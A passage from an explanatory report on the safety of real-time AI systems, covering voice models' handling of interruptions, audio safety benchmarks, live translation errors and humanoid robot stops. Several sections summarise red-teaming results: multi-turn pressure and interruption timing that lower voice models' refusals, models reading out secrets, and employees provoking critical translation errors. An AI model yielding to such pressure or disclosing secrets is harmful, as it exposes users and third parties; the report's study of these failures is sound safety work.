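| Amazon Nova Sonic | 24% | 2.25 s | 98% | 90% | 98% |

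When interrupted, GPT-4o Realtime stopped within about half a word, but it also stopped for almost everything else and answered 91% of remarks meant for other people. Nova Sonic ignored distractions well but carried on with its previous answer in 71% of real interruptions. Nova Sonic's errors are probably worse for an assistant that reads out private information, while stopping needlessly may be worse for one that is giving a safety warning. Moshi usually fell silent or said something irrelevant after an "uh-huh", so a listener who politely said it partway through "Take one now, but never with alcohol" could miss the second half.

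These versions date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave quite differently. The test also omits an interruption that matters for safety, a plain "stop", because all its interruptions contain a new request. Its scoring puts silence in the same category as an irrelevant reply, so a model that obeyed "stop" by saying nothing would fail.

### Refusals over ten rounds

Real calls last many turns, and a model may behave worse as they go on. *MTR-DuplexBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes 100 ten-round conversations with a harmful spoken request in every round. In one version the user waits for the model to finish, and in the other the user interrupts it every time. GPT-4o judges whether the model has refused.

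Moshi refused 91.0% of the requests without interruptions and 90.7% with them. With about 1,000 requests in each version, an average effect of more than two or three percentage points would probably have been detectable. The other three systems refused at least 97% in both versions. Moshi's refusal rate also changed little between rounds, averaging 89.8% in the first five and about 92% in the last five.

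Moshi's other abilities declined more. On ordinary questions, its success rate averaged 54% over the first five rounds and about 30% over the last five. In a separate test, it handled 72.5% of interruptions correctly in the first round but averaged 54.2% over all ten. A long conversation therefore seems to weaken Moshi's timing before it weakens its refusals, and a user's "stop" may be less likely to work late in a call.

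Even with a refusal rate of 91%, a user who made ten harmful requests would get at least one past the model about 61% of the time if failures were independent. Some apparent refusals may also be confused answers that happened to contain nothing harmful, which would fit with Moshi's declining ability to answer ordinary questions.

In September 2026, researchers reported that the timing of interruptions can change how often some open models give harmful answers. This is consistent with Zhang's result, which compares the average with interruptions to the average without them, because an average can stay the same even if interruptions are much riskier at some moments than at others. Developers would need to vary the timing and report the worst results as well as the average.

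The harmful requests in MTR-DuplexBench are also unrelated to one another, so the user never builds on an earlier answer. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied sustained pressure over several turns to a different group of models. Most models' refusal rates for written requests fell below 15%. Spoken requests succeeded less often, which the researchers attribute partly to the models' shorter spoken answers.

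### Hearing a child and answering as usual

Most of these tests use requests whose words are harmful. VoxSafeBench also contains harmless sentences that call for a different answer depending on who is speaking or what is happening nearby. In one set, the speaker asks a question such as how to use a power drill, first in an adult's voice and then in a child's. When the voice is a child's, the model should acknowledge that a child is speaking and suggest getting an adult.

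Wang and colleagues tested eight versions of six models, but not Moshi or PersonaPlex. They reminded every model beforehand that the right answer might depend on the voice or the background. The table compares the best of the eight with the best of three text models, which received the same request and a written note of the cue, such as "The speaker is a child".

| Cue | Best audio model took it into account | Best text model with a written note |
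|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 49.3% | 92.5% |
| Angry delivery | 20.0% | 88.8% |
| Slurred speech | 76.1% | 100% |
| Child in the background | 49.3% | 99.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio gave the child a direct answer every time. Poor audio is unlikely to be the reason, since human listeners identified the child's voice in 98.5% of the clips they checked. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether the speaker was a child or an adult, the leading models were usually right. These models could recognize a child's voice and produce a suitable response, but they didn't take the speaker's age into account when answering an ordinary question.

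More listening time alone may not fix this. The child's voice is audible from the first word, so a full-duplex model would have the cue before it had to answer. Training on examples where the voice changes the right answer seems more promising, but it could conflict with other safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to avoid some judgments about people from their voices, and VoxSafeBench counts refusal as the correct response when a user asks a model to infer sensitive traits from a recording. A developer has to teach a model to notice a child who needs protection without profiling every caller. The model may also mistake an adult with a high voice for a child and annoy them by telling them to get a grown-up.

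Most models refused requests with plainly harmful wording about as often in speech as in text, but secrets were a serious exception. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed account numbers, passwords and similar details in 24% of written tests and 78% of tests with clean audio. A bank that had tested its assistant only in writing would have badly underestimated the risk of it reading out an access code.

### Can automatic judges score spoken safety?

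Nearly all these results depend on an AI judge, which usually reads a transcript. This works fairly well for judging the wording of an answer. Wang and colleagues compared three AI judges and three people on 480 responses, and their agreement was 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Absolute scores are harder to interpret. In MTR-DuplexBench, GPT-4o rated the quality of recorded conversations between real people at an average of only 2.97 out of 5. GPT-4o also divided the same conversation into turns differently from run to run, so Zhang and colleagues ran it six times and combined the results.

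Judges are even weaker on timing. Wu and colleagues found that a language model could not always assess timestamps reliably, and wrote a program to detect interruptions and long silences. Lin and colleagues also used software to measure when each system stopped, and gave GPT-4o only the transcript. Programs also make mistakes. Ohashi and colleagues found that the official script for an earlier Full-Duplex-Bench processed the audio at the wrong sampling rate when it scored listener noises. As a compromise, *CharDuplex* gives the judge timing statistics along with the transcript.

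In Ohashi's tests, a model that said nothing throughout a conversation received the lowest possible score, even on the safety task, where silence would have given no harmful help. But if silence counted as safe, a model that never spoke would get full marks. A better scheme would record harmful speech and failure to respond separately.

Their examiner also could not hear the tested model during its own speech, because small noises kept interrupting it. If the tested model said "yeah" in the middle of a harmful request, the examiner did not hear it, so the test could not show whether such encouragement leads a user to go further.

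Only a judge that hears the recording can tell a firm refusal from a sarcastic one. Ohashi and colleagues suggest that audio models could eventually provide training rewards too. The VoxSafeBench results are a reason for caution, because an audio model that overlooks a child's voice when answering may also overlook it when grading. But the leading models did much better when asked directly. An audio judge might therefore be more reliable if it first answered narrow questions, such as whether the speaker is a child or whether the assistant kept talking after the user said "stop", and a separate step then applied the safety rule. People would still need to listen to a sample of recordings, especially those where the transcript and the audio would lead to different verdicts.

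## Live translation, where a spoken error is already heard

A patient tells an English-speaking doctor through a live translator, "Ich nehme die Tabletten, die Sie mir gegeben haben, nicht" ("I am not taking the tablets you gave me"). The negation, "nicht", is the last word. If the translator starts speaking before he says it, the doctor hears that he is taking the tablets, and she may raise the dose.

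Refusal training and moderation models do little here, because a translator does not choose the message and "I take the tablets" contains nothing harmful. It is a reasonable translation until the patient says his last word, "nicht". No check can detect the fault before then, which sets a minimum for D in the formula for exposure time.

### Speaking a fixed number of words behind

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *STACL*, proposed a simple rule for when to speak, called wait-k. The translator listens to the first k words of the source, which is the sentence it is translating. It then alternates between saying one word and listening to one more. When the source ends, it says the rest. As a formula:

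g(t) = min(k + t − 1, |x|)

Here g(t) is the number of source words the translator has heard when it chooses its t-th word, and |x| is the length of the source.

Under wait-3, the translator chooses its second English word after hearing four German words, "Ich nehme die Tabletten", so it says "I take". At 2.5 words a second, the patient finishes those four words after 1.6 seconds and "nicht" after 4 seconds. Even if the translator detected its mistake as soon as the patient said "nicht", the doctor would be misinformed for 2.4 seconds.

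The translator can say "don't" as its second word only if it has already heard all ten German words, which requires k = 9. It would then stay silent for the first nine words, or 3.6 seconds, of every ten-word sentence, even when the ending is predictable.

Instead of waiting, a translation system can guess. Ma and colleagues trained their model on partial sentences, so it learned to predict words before they were spoken. In their example, a Chinese sentence about President Bush meeting Putin in Moscow has its verb at the end. The model outputs "met" after only the words for "Bush president in Moscow", because many sentences in its training data begin that way and describe a meeting. It would probably get the patient's sentence wrong for the same reason, since most people who start a sentence with "I take the tablets" do take them.

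Ma and colleagues also introduced a standard measure of delay, average lagging:

AL = (1/τ) × Σ [g(t) − (t − 1)/r], summed from t = 1 to τ

The ratio r is the number of words in the translation divided by the number in the source, so (t − 1)/r is how far into the source a translator with no delay would be. The sum stops at τ, the first word the translator chooses with the whole source available.

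Suppose the wait-3 translator says "I take the tablets that you gave me" and the wait-9 translator says "I don't take the tablets you gave me". Both translations have eight words, so r is 0.8. The average lag is 2.1 words (0.85 seconds) for the wrong translation and 8.9 words (3.55 seconds) for the right one. Researchers therefore report quality alongside delay, often with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. But the wrong translation shares seven of its eight words with the right one, so BLEU also detects this error poorly.

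IWSLT, an annual speech translation competition, limited average lag in 2026 to two seconds in its low-latency category and four in its high-latency category, according to *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026). Because the limits apply to averages, a low-latency system can wait 3.6 seconds on one difficult sentence if it is quicker on others. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026), which describes one entry, also reports the median delay and the 99th percentile. A long delay at the 99th percentile isn't necessarily a fault, because the system may be right to wait for a verb or a German "nicht" ("not").

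### Captions can change after they appear

If the translation appears as text, the program can rewrite it. Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2019), in *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation*, had their system translate the current sentence from scratch every time the speech recogniser added to it, and replace the old caption with the new one. This is called re-translation. For the patient's sentence, the doctor might see these captions:

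| Latest words heard | Caption | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Ich nehme die Tabletten | I take the tablets | 0 |
| die Sie mir gegeben haben | I take the tablets you gave me | 0 |
| nicht | I don't take the tablets you gave me | 6 |

The last column shows the erasure, which is the number of words in the old caption after the opening it shares with the new one. The old caption has seven words and shares only the opening "I" with its replacement, so the erasure is 6. The normalised erasure is the total erasure divided by the length of the final caption, here 6/8 = 0.75.

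When translating talks from English into German, the basic system deleted 2.11 words or word pieces for every one in the final caption, so the text flickered constantly. Arivazhagan and colleagues made two changes that reduced the deletions to 0.12 for every one in the final caption. The delay stayed at about 4.1 seconds, and BLEU, a measure of translation quality, fell from 20.4 to 20.2.

The first change hides the last five words of any unfinished sentence. In the patient's case, the caption before "nicht" would shrink to "I take", which is still wrong. The second change biases each new translation towards the old caption. The system halves the probability of every next word, then adds 0.5 to the probability of the word in the same position in the old caption. "Take" therefore has a probability of at least 0.5, and "don't" can have at most 0.5, however probable the model originally made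 it. A program that picked the most likely word at each step would never correct the caption. This system still can, because it compares several candidate sentences and drops the bias once a candidate departs from the old text. But the bias makes a correction harder. The researchers hoped to suppress only superficial changes, and we can't tell from a small fall in BLEU whether they also lost a few vital ones.

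Even a little freedom to revise helps a live translator. *Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation* (Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues, 2020) compared re-translation, limited to fewer than one deleted word for every five in the output, with specialised systems that could only add words. Re-translation matched or beat them. A translator that speaks can't revise this way, because it can't delete words that listeners have already heard.

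Some developers choose append-only output for captions as well. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), which describes another IWSLT entry, explains that flicker can disrupt live readers. *How "Real" is Your Real-Time Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation System?* (2024) notes that readers have to find the changed words and read them again. Captions are only partly revocable, because a doctor who reads "I take the tablets" and then looks up at her patient may miss the correction.

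### Waiting when the model is uncertain

Newer systems decide whether to wait based on what they have heard. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes Hikari, a model that processes speech in 80-millisecond steps. At each step it produces either a piece of the translation or a token that means "wait". In the training examples, each translated word comes only after its source word. When the next word is uncertain, the probability of the waiting token rises. While translating one English sentence into Japanese, Hikari paused for nearly two seconds during a long description of a man with a red hat, then produced the translation in a burst.

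Hikari translates only from English, but suppose someone trained a German version the same way. Training sentences that end in "nicht" would teach it to wait after "I", and the others would teach it to say "take". If one such sentence in twenty ends in "nicht", the model should give "take" a probability of about 95%. Hikari always picks the most likely output, so it would say "take" and be wrong for one patient in twenty. Waiting when uncertain therefore protects much less against rare reversals than against common ambiguities.

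A medical translation system would also have to account for the harm an error could do. If reversing a statement about medicine is fifty times as bad as pausing needlessly, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a reversal exceeds 1 in 51. Koshkin and colleagues were able to make Hikari speak sooner by lowering the score of the waiting token at run time. A developer could try raising that score when the conversation turns to medicines, though this would lengthen the silences.

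Meta's Seamless project is the most fully documented attempt to combine live translation with safety work. *Seamless* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023) describes a streaming model that took speech in 101 languages and produced speech in 36. Before each word, several parts of the network, called attention heads, each estimate the probability that the model has received enough speech to choose it. If the lowest estimate is below a threshold, normally 0.5, the model waits for more speech, so one low estimate is enough to delay a word. During training, a penalty on expected delay keeps the model from waiting for the end of every sentence.

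Surprisingly, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 made the system only slightly more cautious. The average lag of text translated into English rose from 1.59 to 1.84 seconds. BLEU rose from 19.8 to 20.3, compared with 23.7 for the version that received the whole utterance before translating. An extra quarter of a second would rarely be enough to reach a "nicht" at the end of a long sentence.

### Words that the speaker never said

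Waiting does not prevent every error. Before releasing Seamless, Meta asked employees to provoke serious mistakes from two of its models, both of which translate only after hearing the whole utterance. In 301 recorded attempts with spoken output from the first model, SeamlessM4T v2, 59 produced a critical error. Toxic language accounted for 22, grammatical gender for ten and numbers for seven. Five had the opposite meaning or emotion, a category that would include the patient's lost "nicht". The testers were looking for failures, so everyday rates should be much lower.

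Meta paid particular attention to added toxicity, which is offensive language in a translation that wasn't in the source. In one example, "Hi I'm a dark-skinned sister" was translated into Portuguese as a statement that the speaker was dark and stupid. A listener would naturally blame the speaker for the insult.

Barrault and colleagues measured added toxicity in two ways. ETOX counts offensive terms from word lists in 200 languages and flags a sentence if the translation contains more of them than the source. MuTox, a classifier that can work directly on sound, scores the source and the translation, and the researchers flagged a sentence if the translation scored more than 0.5 higher.

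To reduce the problem, they used a method called MinTox. After the model produces a complete translation, a detector checks it for toxic words. If the translation contains toxic words but the source doesn't, the model translates again with those words banned. The table shows the percentage of sentences with added toxicity for SeamlessM4T v2 on a standard test set, averaged over the language pairs in which any occurred.

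| Output | ETOX, before | ETOX, with MinTox | MuTox, before | MuTox, with MinTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, into English | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Text, from English | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Speech, into English | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Speech, from English | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

MinTox removed about four fifths of the added toxicity in text and roughly half in speech, as measured by ETOX's word lists, but it made almost no difference as measured by the MuTox classifier. This is probably because MinTox bans particular words, which is close to what ETOX counts, while MuTox scores the whole utterance and can flag an insult made of ordinary words.

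MinTox compares complete translations with what the speaker said, so in live speech it could act too late. A streaming translator could make the same comparison before saying each word, and hold back an offensive term if nothing the speaker has said so far matches it. This should work better than most checks on unfinished speech, because the speaker has normally said an insult before the translator reaches it.

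### Filters that censor a faithful translation

An ordinary content filter checks only the output, which is the wrong test for a translator. Suppose a witness testifies that her husband told her, "I will kill you." Meta's guidelines for labelling toxic speech list that sentence as an example of violent language, so a filter built on them would remove the most important words of her testimony. The guidelines also cover words for sexual parts of the body, which a patient may need in order to say where it hurts. A translator that omits or softens these words has failed at its task, even if its output is inoffensive.

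MinTox is designed to avoid this by leaving the translation unchanged if it finds toxicity in the source. But that depends on detecting toxicity equally well in both languages. When Barrault and colleagues applied ETOX to transcripts of speech, it found 31% of the toxic utterances in English and 45% in Portuguese, but only 3% in Arabic and 1% in Hindi. If a Hindi speaker reports a threat, the detector will probably miss it in Hindi and may catch it in English. MinTox would then treat the threat as a translation error and ban the correct words, a fault that most affects speakers of languages with poor word lists.

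Translation models can also soften language without any filter. Among the toxicity errors that Meta's testers found in SeamlessM4T v2, 48% were deletions and about 25% were additions. In the second model, SeamlessExpressive, 28% were deletions and 56% were additions, though the testers used different prompts for the two models. Both rates matter in court, because deleting a defendant's insult can mislead a jury as much as adding one.

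### Delays and errors in current systems

Live translation has since become an ordinary product. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (May 2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-Translate, which translates from more than 70 languages into 13. It returns translated audio and pieces of a transcript while the speaker is still talking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-realtime-translate*. *GPT Realtime Translate*, Microsoft's documentation for the same model on its own platform, advertises that the model works "without segmenting or buffering". Developers who want time to check a translation before it plays would have to add a buffer.

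Koshkin and colleagues compared this model with Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, translating English into German, Japanese and Russian. Across fifteen tests, average lag ranged from 2.0 to 4.2 seconds for Google's model and from 3.7 to 8.7 seconds for OpenAI's, including up to about a second of network and server time. OpenAI's slower model scored higher in fourteen of the tests on COMET, which uses a neural network to judge quality, but Google's scored higher on BLEU in thirteen. The COMET result is consistent with the idea that waiting helps, but it is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

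To say "don't" as the second word, a translator needs to be about 3.5 seconds behind the patient at that point. Google's model usually lagged by less than that, and OpenAI's always lagged by more. These lags are averages from tests that all translated from English, so they don't show what either model would do with the patient's sentence. There is pressure to make research systems even faster. *SimPOTrans* (2026) reports an average lag of 1.6 seconds from English into German.

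Delay can also build up. Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, tested ByteDance's Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 and Meta's streaming model on talks of about ten minutes. Spoken Japanese translations tend to last longer than the English sentences they render, by up to about three seconds each, which delays the next translation. Near the end of the talks, the Japanese was more than 200 seconds behind, a delay that could make even an accurate safety briefing useless. Seed LiveInterpret's average lag into Japanese was only 9.4 seconds, partly because the measure excludes everything the system says after the speaker has finished. Chinese translations were usually shorter than the English, and Seed LiveInterpret kept up.

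The same tests exposed a fault that checking only the text would miss. Seed LiveInterpret outputs text alongside its speech. When Xue and colleagues ran its Japanese speech through two speech recognisers, each transcript differed from that text in about 27% of characters, compared with about 5% for Chinese. Because both recognisers gave similar results, the researchers suspect that the synthesised Japanese was poor.

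How these systems compare with human interpreters depends on what they are translating. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, tested five commercial products, including those in Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting, against 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students. All translated two recordings from English into Chinese, a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei. Two expert raters judged how well each translation conveyed the meaning. On the prepared speech, the best product scored in the upper part of the human range. On the interview, no product scored close to the stronger interpreters. People more often left out or rearranged material but kept the overall message, while the machines more often distorted it or lost track of the discussion.

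Even this comparison makes the products look better than they would be at speech, because Ding assessed only the final text on the screen, after each product had made all its revisions. A product that first displayed "I take the tablets" and then corrected itself would have received full marks, but if it had spoken those words, the listener would have heard the mistake.

### How interpreters avoid and repair mistakes

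Human interpreters face the same problem with German word order. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025), a review of what machines could learn from them, lists one strategy as waiting until a sentence can be finished, especially if its opening could mislead. Ding describes how interpreters also restructure sentences to reduce delay. In the patient's case, an interpreter could begin with the tablets: "The tablets you gave me, I don't take." With this order, wait-k needs only k = 5 for every English word to come after its German counterpart. This cuts the opening silence from 3.6 seconds to 2 without guesswork. A model trained on ordinary written translations would probably not learn this order, because they seldom use it.

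An interpreter who has spoken an error can correct it aloud. The US federal courts' standards for contract interpreters require them to correct any error they discover during the proceeding. By convention, court interpreters refer to themselves in the third person ("the interpreter corrects herself") so that nobody mistakes the correction for the witness's own words. Ding cites research by Sperber and colleagues for the view that only human interpreters can currently adapt how they recover from an error to the circumstances.

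A machine could attempt something similar by re-translating in the background. After each sentence, a second model would translate it in full and compare the result with what the listener heard. If the meaning differed, the system would say, for example, "Translator's correction: he is not taking the tablets." The comparison would have to ignore changes of style. The basic caption system deleted more than two words for every one it kept, and a spoken translator that announced each of those changes would interrupt too often to be usable.

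Seamless and Seed LiveInterpret can both imitate the speaker's voice. If the correction came in the patient's voice, the doctor might think the patient had changed his mind or was being evasive about his tablets. A separate voice would make clear that the mistake was the system's. Each correction also takes a few seconds to say, which puts the translation further behind unless the speaker pauses.

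### Evidence for use in hospitals and courts

Rules that rely on human review work poorly for live speech. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services required health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations when accuracy is essential. A translator can review a discharge letter before the patient reads it, but reviewing a live conversation would mean stopping it after every sentence. A hospital that did this might as well have the human interpret.

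The other option is to test the system thoroughly beforehand. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, published a framework for this in October 2026. It is about voice systems in health care generally, not only translators, and has six parts:

- recognising speech that matters clinically
- preserving the meaning the patient intended
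- fitting advice to local medical practice
- noticing danger and passing the case to a person who can actually respond
- making sure that patients understand what they hear and can act on it
- governance across all of these

Developers would first define exactly what the system is for, and clinicians would decide which errors count as critical. The framework then applies "non-compensatory" safety gates, meaning a good score in one part cannot make up for a critical failure in another. In Hussein's hypothetical case, a system follows up with Somali-speaking patients after surgery. It performs well on average but misses a warning sign, and that miss alone could keep it out of use.

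Hussein calls the framework an untested conceptual proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it is practical or that it improves patients' health. A gate does suit live translation, because losing one "nicht" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing an average score. But to be reasonably confident that a translator reverses fewer than one negated sentence in a thousand, testers would need to run about 3,000 such sentences without a failure, with a new set for every language pair.

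## Emergency stops, safe distances and robots that fall when switched off

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in western China. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, his mother said he was not seriously hurt. The database, a public record of harm involving AI, lists the robot as probably a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree and the cause of the kick as not established.

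Blaze Media's *Viral robot kung-fu kicks small child, drawing mom's ire* (2026) puts the kick seven seconds into the routine. The robot then backed slowly away, so somebody was probably controlling it. RT en Español, a Russian state broadcaster, reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the boy's parents complained that staff were operating the robot and gave no help afterwards. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, says the moves were programmed and the boy leaned in close. Both accounts could be true, because an operator can start a programmed kick by pressing a button.

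Press reports contain much less from the park. The parents went to the police, and critics faulted the venue for not apologising, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). In *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, Prada (2026) writes that engineers considered the robot to be functioning "as intended", but names no engineer and gives no source.

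Once the robot had begun to spin, probably nobody could have stopped it in time. A fast kick takes well under a second, and a person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to what they see, before pressing a button and waiting for the motors to respond. But the operator had seven seconds to notice that children were within reach and end the routine. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in China Newsweek, reports that the venue had no solid barrier and that many children were watching up close. A barrier would have protected the child without anyone having to react.

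An operator is a weak safeguard because the same person also gives the robot its commands. In November 2025, at a science museum in Xiangyang, another Unitree robot took two steps forward, spun and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, knocking out four of her teeth. In 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a museum official says the operator misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. If the operator thought the girl was far enough away, he had no reason to press stop.

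### How industrial robots stop

Factory robots have two kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by hitting a red button, and someone then has to reset the button and restart the robot. A sensor triggers a protective stop, for example when someone steps through a light beam, and the robot can often resume work after the person leaves.

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories:

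| Category | What happens | Effect on an arm bolted to the floor | Effect on a robot balancing on two legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors ends at once | Mechanical brakes clamp the joints | The robot falls |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then lose power | The arm stops under control, then the brakes hold it | The robot stops, then falls unless it has first reached a stable posture |
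| 2 | The motors brake the machine and keep their power | The motors hold the arm still | The robot stands and keeps adjusting its balance |

A category 0 stop works even if the software that controls the motors has failed, but it relies entirely on the mechanical brakes, and a fast arm may leave its planned path as it slows. In a category 1 stop, the motors can slow the arm along that path if they and their controller still work.

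An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A protective stop can also be category 2 if a separate monitor checks that the robot stays still and cuts the power if it moves. A category 2 stop suits work where people often come close, because the arm doesn't have to restart each time.

### The distance a robot needs to stop

A protective stop prevents a collision only if the sensor detects the person far enough away. ISO, the international standards body, gave a formula for this protective separation distance in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for robots that work near people. With D for the time the system takes to detect the person and order a stop, and S for the time the robot then takes to stop, as in the formula for exposure time, it reads:

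Separation distance = H × (D + S) + R × D + L + C + Z

H is the person's speed and R is the robot's. L is the distance the robot travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that the specification assumes if nothing measures it. The robot moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.3 seconds, over 0.15 metres. Without C and Z, the distance is:

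1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 of the 0.89 metres, or nearly three quarters. Better brakes on the robot therefore help mainly by giving the person less time to walk. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, because both the person and the robot keep moving. If an AI vision model took 0.7 seconds to recognise the person, the distance would grow to 2.45 metres.

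The allowances can be large too. A laser scanner near the floor detects ankles, but a person's outstretched arm can reach well ahead of their feet. Allowing 0.85 metres for the arm nearly doubles the distance in the example, to 1.74 metres.

ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 2, on robot applications, now includes the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, among them the method for keeping people at a calculated distance from the robot.

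By the same arithmetic, a show needs much more room if it relies on an operator to stop the robot. The operator has to notice the danger and press a button, so D is probably at least a second. With D at one second and the other numbers unchanged, the distance rises to 3.23 metres, or 5.05 metres if a child runs in at 3 metres per second. A spectator at arm's length from the robot is far inside either distance, however alert the operator is. ISO 10218 doesn't cover such shows, because its scope excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach.

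The standard also allows robots to touch people in some applications, as long as the force and pressure stay below limits that depend on the part of the body. Designers can meet these limits with light, slow, padded arms that stop when they sense contact. A robot that performs spinning kicks is unlikely to meet them. Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at 100 newtons, comparable to a 10-kilogram object, but appears to have confused force with torque, since Prada cites over 100 newton metres for the robot's joints. How hard a kick lands also depends on the speed and mass of the leg and on what it hits.

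A robot that senses contact can at least stop before it hits someone again. In March 2026, a robot dancing in a shopping mall in Shaanxi hit a child in the face with its arm and continued its routine, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. A protective stop triggered by the impact would not have prevented that blow, but it would have stopped the routine.

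### When a balancing robot loses power

The separation formula assumes that a robot is harmless once it has stopped. This is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor, whose brakes hold it in place without power. But a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall uncontrollably.

Brakes on the joints would not solve this, because a robot that locks up on one foot in the middle of a step still falls over. If a 1.7-metre robot locks its joints while leaning five degrees towards someone, it takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor, and its head lands at about seven metres per second. These figures treat the robot as a uniform rigid rod.

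For the separation formula, the fall then becomes part of the stop. S is 1.2 seconds and L is the 1.7 metres of floor that the robot covers as it falls. The other numbers stay the same:

1.6 × (0.1 + 1.2) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 1.7 = 3.88 metres

This is more than four times the distance for the arm. If the joints go limp instead, the robot will probably crumple closer to its feet, but the direction of its fall is harder to predict. A load in its hands would add to its weight and reach.

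If an operator in Urumqi had cut the G1's power during the spin, the robot, standing on one leg with children around it, would have fallen. By Prada's account it weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms), so the fall might have hurt someone even if the kick had missed.

Humanoids also fall without anyone switching them off. A robot developed by XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, fell on stage in Shenzhen in early 2026, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026). Keeping the power on after a fall can also be dangerous. Blaze Media describes a street performance in February at which a robot tumbled and flailed while a man, probably its owner, tried to grab it. It kicked him in the face, reportedly bloodying his nose. A robot already on the floor has little further to fall, so a category 0 stop is then the right choice.

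### A robot that kneels

A balancing robot needs a safe state that it can reach before anyone cuts its power. Agility Robotics showed one possibility in September 2026 with its humanoid Digit 5, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes as a milestone for the industry.

*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The posture serves a mechanical purpose by lowering the robot's centre of gravity and, if its base is broad enough, letting it stay down without balancing. Agility's announcement, which Tangermann quotes, describes a robot that monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". The company's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi,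 said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

Stepping aside lets the robot keep working, but it depends on predicting well where the person will go. Standing still is close to a category 2 stop. It makes the robot's position predictable within a fraction of a second, but the robot could still lose its balance. Sitting or kneeling removes most of that risk, and if the power is then cut, the sequence amounts to a category 1 stop.

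Kneeling takes time, though. If the robot took 0.1 seconds to react and two seconds to get down, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.36 metres in that time. Adding the 0.1 metres that the robot walks before it reacts gives about 3.5 metres, not much less than the distance for a fall. Kneeling still helps a person who arrives early, because the robot is lowering itself under control instead of toppling onto them.

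Blind corners are hard for this design to handle because the robot's cameras can't see through the wall. A person who appears two metres away reaches the robot in 1.25 seconds, when it may be only partly down. The warehouse operator could make the robot walk slowly near corners, put sensors on the far side, or stop people and robots from sharing narrow aisles. A robot that knelt for every passer-by in a busy aisle would also get little work done, which gives the operator a reason to ask for a shorter detection distance.

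Digit 5 can repeatedly lift up to 50 pounds, so testers would need to check that it can kneel with a full load, on a slope and after one joint has failed. They would also need to know what it does if the battery fails, since it can't kneel without power. The remaining protection then is to keep people out of reach of a falling robot.

ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, including robots on legs and robots that balance on two wheels. Until ISO publishes it, manufacturers have to argue from general machine-safety standards that their way of stopping is safe, and buyers have no common test for comparing one kneeling robot with another. Because the planned standard is for industrial robots, it would not settle what a humanoid needs to be safe at an amusement park. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi,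 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology was advancing.

### Keeping the stop separate from the AI model

If the AI model that plans a robot's movements also decides when to stop, a single mistake, such as failing to recognise a child in a costume as a person, can both make the planned movement unsafe and prevent the stop. Engineers therefore give the stop its own path to the motors that doesn't depend on the model.

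In a typical industrial robot, the emergency button holds two electrical contacts closed. Pressing it opens both, and opening either one stops the robot. A broken wire has the same effect, so the robot stops instead of running without a working button. When the circuit loses voltage, the motor drives can no longer produce torque, which engineers call safe torque off. The motors then do not respond even if the AI model keeps issuing commands.

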